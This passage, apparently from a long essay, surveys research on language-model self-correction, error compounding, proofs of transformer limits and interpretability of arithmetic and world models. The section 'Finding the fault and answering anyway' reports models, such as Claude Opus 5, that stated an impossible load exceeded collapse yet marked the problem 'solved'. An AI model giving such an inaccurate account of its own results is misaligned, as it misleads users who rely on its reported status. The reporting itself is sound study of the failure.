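The reader who tried the puzzle using only text made similar errors, such as trying to move Star into a square that Leaf occupied. He kept having to write "oops", and said he would normally have deleted such slips without mentioning them. The clearest difference between him and Claude was that his checks worked. He caught several of his errors by drawing the board and comparing it with what he remembered, and he ended with a good argument that his 15 moves were the minimum, though he was only 80 percent sure of his solution.

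### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 users discovered that asking ChatGPT for one produced a long string of wrong symbols and retractions. It would output a dragon, identify it as a dragon, then present a horse as the real seahorse. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quoted ChatGPT alternating between yes and no, and reported that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly without alternating.

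The programmer Theia Vogel investigated the cause with a "logit lens", a method that reads a network's intermediate layers as if they were its final output. According to the summary of her findings in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), the model's late layers build a representation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This works well for an emoji that exists. An explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?* says that the final layer then compares the representation with the tokens the model can produce and, since none of them is a seahorse emoji, picks something close, such as a horse or a fish.

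The wrong symbol then becomes part of the model's input, and the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse. So it retracts the symbol and tries again. But it still works from the premise that a seahorse emoji exists, so it builds much the same representation and produces another near miss.

The model is wrong about whether a seahorse emoji exists, and a model that had learned there is none could answer no. Spicker therefore seems wrong to argue that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, that only its output fails, and that no amount of factual training would help. Many people also believe the emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may have picked up the belief from them, or may have inferred it from the many other sea creatures that do have emoji. She adds that a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

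ChatGPT thus detected that each symbol was wrong but not that there is no seahorse emoji. A person who believed there was one would scroll through the emoji on a phone, fail to find it and eventually conclude that it doesn't exist. A model without search has no such outside test. In one exchange that a user posted, Claude 4 did conclude after two wrong symbols that there was probably no seahorse emoji, but when the user asked if it was sure, it reversed that conclusion and started again.

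Something similar happens with ordinary facts. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often got stuck repeating themselves when asked for long lists, such as every episode of *The Wire*. Altering a small part of each network reduced the repetition. But when the two larger models had room to write at length, many of the remaining failures became endless self-correction. One model spent thousands of tokens revisiting the title of a single episode, and some runs included remarks such as "I must be hallucinating".

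Lazaridis and colleagues have not established the cause, but they point out that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact. A person who couldn't remember the title would normally leave a gap and go on. The model detected that something was wrong but did not use that to decide when to stop, even though models can often distinguish, to some degree, facts they have learned from facts they haven't.

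### Asking a model to review its answer

In 2023 several research groups reported that models improved when they reviewed their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevented the model from changing an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of review.

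| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The gains from guided correction are less impressive than they look. The common-sense test is multiple choice with five options. If a model is told that its answer is wrong and picks at random among the options it has not tried, two more attempts will fix about half of its errors. Random guessing alone would therefore have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 88 percent.

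The unaided losses also need care. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the review, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *s* the share of right answers it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = f(1 − a) − sa

GPT-4 began at 95.5 percent in mathematics. If it had changed 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed every error. To improve, it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, so its decline is compatible with a fair ability to find errors. A high starting score does not explain the decline of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which fell from 62 percent to 36.5 when a ratio of less than two would have been enough to improve.

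Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was right. They also tested a method in which three copies of a model debate one another's answers. It scored 83.0 percent with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the research, agreed that self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, and added that it could also work after training on a large amount of data. Later that year, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave an example of such training. The researchers had a model answer competition-style mathematics problems twice and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to improve its second attempts. The trained model's accuracy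 rose by 4.4 percentage points between the first and second attempts. It corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, up from 9.5 percent before training. The larger change was that it replaced right answers with wrong ones less often, with the rate falling from 15.8 percent to 1.4 percent.

### A blind spot for one's own errors

When a model leaves an error standing, it may not know better, or it may know better but not look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply contains it, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

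B = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when it is the user's)

where success means reaching the right final answer despite the error. A model that handles both equally well scores 0, and one that never corrects itself but does correct the user scores 1.

Fourteen open, non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for errors in their own output. They often corrected the identical errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average and brought some models close to the level of their reasoning versions.

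| Model | Success after its own planted error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding "Wait" hints that an answer is wrong, though, and in this test it was added only to wrong answers. In ordinary use nobody knows which answers need it, and adding it to all of them would presumably make some right answers wrong, as the reviews in Huang's experiments did.

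Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of model answers, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two of the collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. People delete their slips before anyone sees them, so the finished writing that models learn from rarely contains an error followed by its correction. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of those examples were not mathematical, but the tests mostly were, so the model had apparently learned a general habit. This is strong evidence that the failure is one of degree, because so little training brought out an ability the network already had.

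The evidence is much weaker for errors that models make themselves. When Tsui collected such errors and showed them to the models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. He treats this as a minimum because it counts only errors a model demonstrably had the knowledge to catch. The models may have been unable to correct many of the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends that a model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own. If Tsui's figures carry over, this will help only a little.

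*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) concludes that the four fairly small open models it tested fail to correct themselves mainly because they don't monitor their reasoning as they go, and that they do change course when researchers insert an expression of doubt. But even when the researchers located the error, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems, so repair must be a serious difficulty too. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that repair can fail because a model that has noticed a conflict finds no better idea, or because it finds one and doesn't adopt it.

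### Finding the fault and answering anyway

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied models that could identify a fault but did not act on it. They gave 12 models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed was up to 30 percent above the point at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so at least one of the requested quantities had no valid value. The models had to label each answer "solved" or "cannot solve".

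In 20 beam problems, the load exceeded the collapse load by 10 or 30 percent, which made them impossible to solve. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two of them, Claude Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none. Poor calculation doesn't explain this, because when Yang and Wang asked for the collapse load in separate questions, these models' typical error was at most 0.014 percent. In one reply, Opus 5 wrote that the load was beyond collapse, but still gave the bending moment that would remain after unloading and marked the problem "solved".

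Yang and Wang then wrote 80 new problems, half of them impossible. One version asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, and Opus 5 got all 80 right. When it had to give full answers to the same problems, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones. It could tell whether a design was feasible, but its use of that judgement depended on what else the question asked for.

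The format may be partly responsible, because it used one status for four answers about each beam, and three of those answers remained valid even at loads that would make the beam collapse. With a separate status for each answer, Opus 5 rejected 14 of the 20 original impossible beams instead of 3. On the new problems, however, separate statuses made no consistent difference. The original beam problems also left an assumption about the supports unstated. Stating it and declaring the figures exact raised Opus 5's rejections only from 0 to 5 out of 20. Of the 15 replies that still accepted an impossible beam, 13 said that the load was too high.

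Some newer models did not have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received in the main tests and none of the 70 possible ones. This suggests that Opus 5's failure was one of degree. But the study used only two types of problem, so it can't show whether Opus 5.5 generally acts on what it notices.

### How errors add up over many steps

Noticing errors matters most in long tasks. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1 percent error rate, a 100-step task succeeds only 37 percent of the time. In 2023 Yann LeCun used this kind of argument to claim that language models, which write one token after another, were bound to drift from correct answers. Sotala similarly worried that longer chains of reasoning give reasoning models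 more opportunities to make errors they fail to catch.

The reply is that an error matters only if it survives. If the model catches and repairs a proportion *c* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
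| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

A model that catches nine in ten of its errors is left with a tenth as many, so it can work about ten times as long before it becomes as unreliable as a model that catches none. People also make errors at some rate in every long piece of work, and they finish it because they find most of them, so the argument does not identify a defect peculiar to language models. The dispute is over what share of their errors models catch (*c*) and whether training can raise it.

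The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to be caught. In practice, one error often leads to others. Tsui cites research on "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a false statement and then writes further statements that agree with it. Lazaridis and colleagues compare the endless self-corrections they describe to a failure in which a model treats its own uncertain revisions as new evidence.

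Errors can also cluster in particular tasks, which makes the plain argument too pessimistic. If one task in ten has a 10 percent error rate per step and the others have none, the average is still 1 percent per step, but 90 percent of 100-step tasks succeed without any correction. A 90 percent success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good at catching its errors.

The reply also assumes that checking does no harm. If the model corrects nine in ten of its errors but spoils 1 percent of the steps it got right, it has a 33 percent chance of completing 100 steps, slightly worse than with no checking. Huang and colleagues found this problem in whole answers, and it explains why training a model to leave right answers alone is so valuable.

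The value of *c* is also unlikely to stay the same as models improve. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper. We should expect this even if stronger models are better at checking, because they no longer make the careless errors that are easiest to catch, and their remaining errors are harder to catch.

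A model's checks are least useful when they fail for the same reason as its first attempt. Claude reviewed its seventh move repeatedly and missed the same collision each time, so its later checks added almost nothing to the first. A compiler or proof checker does not fail for the same reasons as the model, so its result is much closer to the independent check that the formula assumes. This is probably a large part of why GPT-5.4 did much better in obscure programming languages once it could repeatedly run and correct its programs.

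## Proofs of limits and studies of what models have learned

A theorem can show that a network is incapable of a task, because it can cover every network of a given design, however developers train it. Claude's failures to notice the collision in the sliding puzzle could not show that the network was incapable of keeping track of six tiles, no matter how often they occurred. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about the limits of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

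### Keeping track of five cups

A transformer takes in its whole input at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small calculation then updates each position separately. A longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out, the fixed number of layers limits how many calculations in a single pass can be done in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

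Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody repeatedly swaps two of them.

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E |
| 4 and 5 | C B D E A |
| 1 and 5 | A B D E C |
| 1 and 2 | B A D E C |

To find where cup A ended up, a person would follow the swaps one by one, so a thousand swaps would take a thousand steps. Some similar problems have a shortcut. After a thousand flips of a light switch, the light is back in its original state, and a network can work this out by counting all the flips at once, because only their number matters. With the cups, the order of the swaps matters too. Shortcuts still exist for up to four cups, but researchers usually conjecture that none exists for five.

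The theorem compares transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates, some of which can detect whether most of their inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so does the combined circuit. If tracking five cups lies outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

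Trained networks behave as the theorem suggests they should. In 2024 William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal trained small networks on tracking problems that each had 60 possible states. When the problem was to track five items as they were rearranged, transformers needed more layers as the list of changes got longer. When it was equivalent to counting around a clock face with 60 positions, a few layers were enough even for longer lists. A recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one piece at a time, could track the five items with a single layer.

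### What the theorem depends on

The limit is much less severe than it sounds, because a network doesn't have to follow the cups one swap at a time. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that letting the number of layers grow even this slowly probably takes transformers beyond TC⁰. To achieve the same with wider layers, the width would probably have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

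GPT-3 had 96 layers. If each round of pairing took four of them, the network could in principle combine about 17 million swaps in one pass, far more than would fit in its input. So the theorem cannot explain why a large model loses track of a puzzle after a few moves. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, but real models have a maximum input length.

The network's limits also depend on its numerical precision. The theorem allows the number of digits in the network's calculations to grow slowly with input length. If that number is fixed, Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the network falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits cannot determine for inputs of every length whether most entries are ones. With unlimited precision the network could do more, but researchers consider that unrealistic.

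The result about the cups also rests on a conjecture, and would lose its support if that conjecture were disproved. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input's length. Such conjectures can turn out to be wrong. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The theorems about transformers don't depend on that hypothesis, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted in December that the question of whether P equals NP was still open.

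The most important assumption is that the model answers in one pass. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so writing out steps lets it use the results of earlier passes. The table gives the main results for an input of length *n*. Some of these results assume a simplified form of attention.

| Intermediate steps written | What a transformer can compute | Can it track five cups? |
|---|---|---|
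| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if the conjecture is true |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No, if the conjecture is true |
| About *n* | Everything that takes linear time, nothing that needs more than quadratic time | Yes |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Yes |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Yes |

For the cups, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass has to apply only one swap. In the general proofs, the transformer similarly records each action of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements, looks for the last time the head was in that place, and reads what the machine wrote there.

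Ten written steps would be too few for a thousand swaps. Taking a vote among many short answers would not help either, because counting the votes adds only a little depth to the circuit. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a related problem, whether a route connects two points in a network, to argue that one long chain of reasoning can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. This suggests that the limit can be recognized in practice by accuracy that falls towards guessing as the list gets longer, however many times the model is asked, and recovers when the model writes out its steps.

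*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out that a network can never learn what it cannot compute, but a proof that it can compute something doesn't show that training will teach it to. Claude wrote out its moves in the sliding puzzle, and about fifteen would have been enough to solve it, so these theorems don't imply that it had to fail.

People have a similar limit when they answer at a glance. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard observed that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so anything the brain does in half a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Hardly anyone could look at a list of a thousand swaps and immediately say where a cup ends up, but most people could work it out with time and paper, as a model can with written steps. People can also keep thinking silently, which a standard transformer can't do. Developers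 can remove that difference too, as Geiping's experimental model shows by reworking its internal state before answering.

### Whether a machine can learn human behaviour from examples

In 2024, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a far more ambitious theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They said they had proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could solve large cases.

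They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some given length, that behaves acceptably in new situations slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that would be acceptable in situation *s*, the requirement is

P(the program's behaviour is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

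where ε can be very small. Setting the bar so low makes the theorem stronger, since anything more demanding would be at least as hard.

The proof starts from a problem known to be intractable under standard assumptions. Someone receives sample yes-or-no questions with their answers and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a reliable method, running it on the samples and testing whether the resulting program beat chance would solve this problem efficiently, so under those assumptions the method cannot exist.

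In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this argument. In the intractable problem, the samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a lot of structure. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic function built to look random. The proof shows only that no method learns from every source, which was already known.

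He also points out that the mathematics would be the same if "human-like behaviour" were replaced with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. Networks have been able to learn that task since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. To repair it, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it includes hard cases. One might try arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people need paper for complicated algorithms, and that learning may become much easier if the training data includes what they write on it. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines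 can learn human-level cognition. His reply appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026.

If the theorem applied to every learner, it would apply to children, who learn human behaviour from far fewer examples. A defender could answer that evolution gives children a head start. But Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that evolution is a physical process, so if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, either they arose by an astronomically unlikely accident or P equals NP.

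That argument works better against broad claims of intractability than against van Rooij's theorem, because evolution did not have to imitate an existing target and could settle for whatever survived. But it still raises the question of why engineers couldn't also build a useful head start into a network. Van Rooij applies this kind of analysis to people too. In a paper with de Haan and Wareham, she applied it to cognitive scientists, who have to infer from a system's behaviour what processes could be producing it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects more generally that intractability arguments ignore constant factors and extra resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects.

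### Errors that no system can avoid

In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that every language model wrongly answers some questions that have computable answers, and concluded that hallucination is inevitable. The proof uses only the fact that the model is a computer program, so it would apply equally to a person whose statements a program could in principle reproduce. Like Kalai and colleagues' statistical lower bound on false statements, it does not identify a fault peculiar to language models. It also doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong, and they may be ones nobody would ask.

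Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it can decline to answer. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

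Suppose that system A examines computer programs and judges whether they always stop. We can write a program G whose input is another program, P, together with a record of A's work on P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops. If so, G runs P on the same input G received and returns something different from P's result. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve G. If it did, we could give G a copy of itself and the record of that approval, and G would have to return something different from what it returns. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always stops, even though A cannot approve it.

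The people in this story succeed because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate. A second computer program with the same premise could write the same proof. People also have an equivalent blind spot. J. R. Lucas had argued that such theorems prove minds are not machines, and in 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied by showing that everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Panigrahy and Sharan don't endorse Lucas's conclusion. Their theorem has no bearing on coffee mugs, because it concerns systems that never make a false claim, and no current language model is one.

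Guerzhoy surveyed sceptical arguments and found that a surprising number, once stated precisely, are claims about what networks can learn from a feasible amount of data. In 2020, for example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that neither GPT-2 nor any other system trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which appeared the same year, could do it. Researchers have to examine such a system's internal workings to find out what it has learned when it gives the right answer.

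### How models add

In the best-known study of this kind, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer at around 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

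People show a similar mismatch. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often explain their choices with plausible reasons that had not influenced them. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition separately. The part that handled last digits was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number, so it was more general than a memorized answer.

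The two paths give an exact answer only if the estimate narrows it to a range of no more than ten numbers, so that only one of them has the right last digit. For example, only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5. An estimate that may be off by 1 percent in either direction leaves a range as wide as 2 percent of the answer, which is narrow enough only for answers up to about 500. For larger answers, the network would need more precise estimates or separate methods for the middle digits. That would explain why accuracy falls as numbers get longer, and why the small model that Bolton and colleagues tested often got products nearly right but seldom exactly right.

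Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024 after examining several open models. They found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. Many of these neurons together raised the probability of the right answer, and none computed the sum alone. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

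In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described something more like a procedure. The models they studied represented numbers along a helix, a spiral that repeats at intervals such as ten and a hundred, and appeared to add by rotating it. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number could be a component of a rotation. But they lead to different expectations about how well a model will handle new sums, because a rotation works for any pair of numbers within its range.

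These findings support the claim that the mechanism differs from how people do arithmetic on paper. They are weaker evidence that it differs from mental arithmetic, in which people also estimate, use remembered facts, and check last digits. A model that writes out a long sum column by column is using the school method, however it computes each step.

### Boards and maps inside the network

A network that has learned a game only as a set of likely moves needs no representation of the board. To test whether a network learns more than that, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT in 2022 on random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The training data listed only the moves. The network learned to propose legal moves almost every time. It still did so when the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from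 the training data and tested it on those games, which it could not have memorized.

They then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and it was right about 98 percent of the time. A network might contain such information without using it, so they also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. Such interventions, like Studdiford and Lupyan's on attention heads, are much stronger evidence that a network uses information than being able to read that information from its activity.

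In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, cites the Othello research as direct evidence that language models work by building models of the world.

Others doubt that these representations are coherent. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues found that the Othello network worked out its board with many local rules, each covering a few squares, and apparently without a general rule for flipping discs. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to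 pass over others. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets and forced detours, one network's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to 67 percent.

Vafa and colleagues also proposed a good test of coherence. Two routes that end at the same corner should leave a driver with the same options, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same moves after either one. Many networks that made almost no illegal moves failed this test. Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on sensible ones, probably because the random routes covered more unusual places. If so, part of the incoherence came from the training data.

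People's mental maps are not coherent either. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found in 1978 that most people think San Diego is west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, when it is actually east. People seem to assemble their sense of geography from pieces that don't fit together. But a driver who meets a closed street can usually find a way round it, at least by looking at the road, while Vafa's networks had only their record of turns. A map made of local rules may be good enough for ordinary trips and fail only on unusual ones, which would produce the sort of brittleness that users notice.

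### Patterns before rules

Bhatia's 15 puzzle can serve as a test of the same kind. His artificial language has 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, the blank and a full stop. Each training sentence gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then the number of each tile that moves, and ends with the full stop. The sentence never shows the board again, so the network has to work out where the tiles are after each move.

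Every one of the million solutions therefore included a board one move from the end, and the trained network almost always made that last move correctly when it came at the end of a long solution. It failed when given the same position as a starting board, even though the correct move depends only on where the tiles are now. The network evidently did not choose its moves from a single representation of the board that it could use however the position arose. It may have learned what the teacher algorithm does at each stage of a solution, and no solution in its training data began with a nearly solved board.

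*Epicycles All The Way Down* (Krishnan, 2025) offers a general account of such failures, based on the difference between a pattern and its generator, the rule that produces it. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' movements quite well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to larger ones, without knowing the law of gravity. In Krishnan's view, language models also learn patterns first and often stop before they learn the generator, so they do well on familiar problems and make silly mistakes on less familiar ones. He once tried to learn poker in the same way, from the outcomes of hands instead of by calculating the odds, and made little progress.

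His reason is that many different rules can produce the same data, so the data alone is not enough to identify the right rule. He cites E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, for a rich enough class of languages, no method can be sure of identifying the right language from correct examples alone. But Gold was studying how children learn language, and his theorem applies to them too. They learn anyway, presumably because they favour some rules over others from the start. Neural networks also favour some solutions over others, as Krishnan acknowledges.

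He tried to train small transformers on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a complete rule is a list of eight next states. He offers these experiments, and others with combined waves, as cases where networks imitated the pattern without reliably finding the rule.

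He also cites a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions accurately, but when they adapted it to predict forces, the results implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for different samples of solar systems. A footnote to Krishnan's essay rightly adds that the network might have been able to represent the true law but did not learn it.

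There is good evidence from a small case that a model can learn patterns first and then, with more of the same training, the rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the possible sums. It soon memorized those but got nearly all the others wrong. After much more training on the same examples, it began to get the others right too. The researchers found that the network had learned a general procedure based on rotations, which had developed gradually while it still seemed to be relying on memory.

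Children also learn patterns before rules. Many say "went" correctly at first, then "goed" once they pick up the rule for past tenses, and later learn the exceptions. So this order doesn't by itself separate models from people. Krishnan's stronger claim is that the process of getting from patterns to rules is not robust enough in models, and that larger scale will probably stop being sufficient at some point. He accepts that reasoning lets a model search for a better rule and check it, but he thinks the reasoning has the same problem, because the model has also learned its ways of reasoning as patterns. A clock with 113 hours is much simpler than the world, and the taxi networks show that a network can predict very well without a coherent map. None of these experiments shows how much training on a much wider range of problems would help.

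### Tracing a failure to its cause

The best evidence of what causes a failure is a change that removes it. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse gave a clear example in their 2024 study of addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models received long numbers in groups of up to three digits, counted from the left, so 8765432 became 876, 543 and 2. Adding 4321987 gives 13087419, which the model had to write as 130, 874 and 19. The groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question, because the answer has one more digit.

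Putting commas in the numbers makes the groups start from the right:

8,765,432 + 4,321,987 = 13,087,419

With commas, the last groups, 432 and 987, add up to 1,419, which gives 419 and carries 1. The middle groups and the carried 1 make 1,087, and the first groups make 13. Singh and Strouse found that adding commas greatly improved accuracy. The network had not changed, so much of the failure came from the format of its input. The gap in accuracy between the formats was smaller in larger models, which had apparently learned to compensate.

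Tokens also hide the letters inside words. Rabe and colleagues improved letter counting by giving a model information about spelling, so the format must be part of the cause there too. It is not the whole cause, since ChatGPT once said that "strawberry" has two r's even after a user had spelled the word out. Models also have to learn a procedure for counting the letters.

Different training largely fixed several other failures. The reversal curse mostly disappeared when Golovneva and colleagues added reversed text, and Tsui greatly reduced a model's blind spot for its own errors with a few thousand examples that contained corrections. Bhatia's gap almost certainly belongs with these. In each case, a network with the same architecture could have done better, so these count as failures of kind only if the training is held fixed.

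Researchers have traced much less to the architecture itself. The clear case is the difficulty models have following a long series of changes without writing anything down, a limit that writing out the steps removes. Nobody has traced the car-wash answer, the miscounted mugs or the collision in Claude's sliding puzzle to a proven limit on what a transformer can compute.

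## Performance on problems that no one had solved

If no proven limit on the architecture explains the familiar failures, the limit might come from the training data. In the strongest version of the view that these failures are of kind, a model can only rearrange what people have written. Altered versions of familiar problems test this weakly, because the model has seen something close to each of them. An unsolved problem is the hardest test available, because nobody could have put its solution in the training data.

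An unsolved problem can still be familiar. A famous conjecture has agreed definitions, partial results and decades of papers on methods that almost work, while a game invented last week has no such literature, even if a child could learn it in five minutes. A model that proves conjectures has produced new answers, but it may still depend on recorded methods.

### Whether models can have new ideas

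In the 2025 written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave three reasons for doubting that language models were close to general intelligence. The models did badly on truly novel tasks. They needed far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. And a person who knew everything a model knows could do many things the model can't, so models must generalize very differently from people. He also distinguished originating an idea from copying it. He wrote that children, unlike models, work out the concept of a chair largely by themselves and later attach the word to it.

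His opponent, Abram Demski, agreed that the models of the time had all three weaknesses. He found no flaw in a model's textbook explanations of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it made basic mistakes as soon as a question differed from the textbook's. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, its proof usually assumed the conclusion. Newer versions made the same error, but it was harder to spot.

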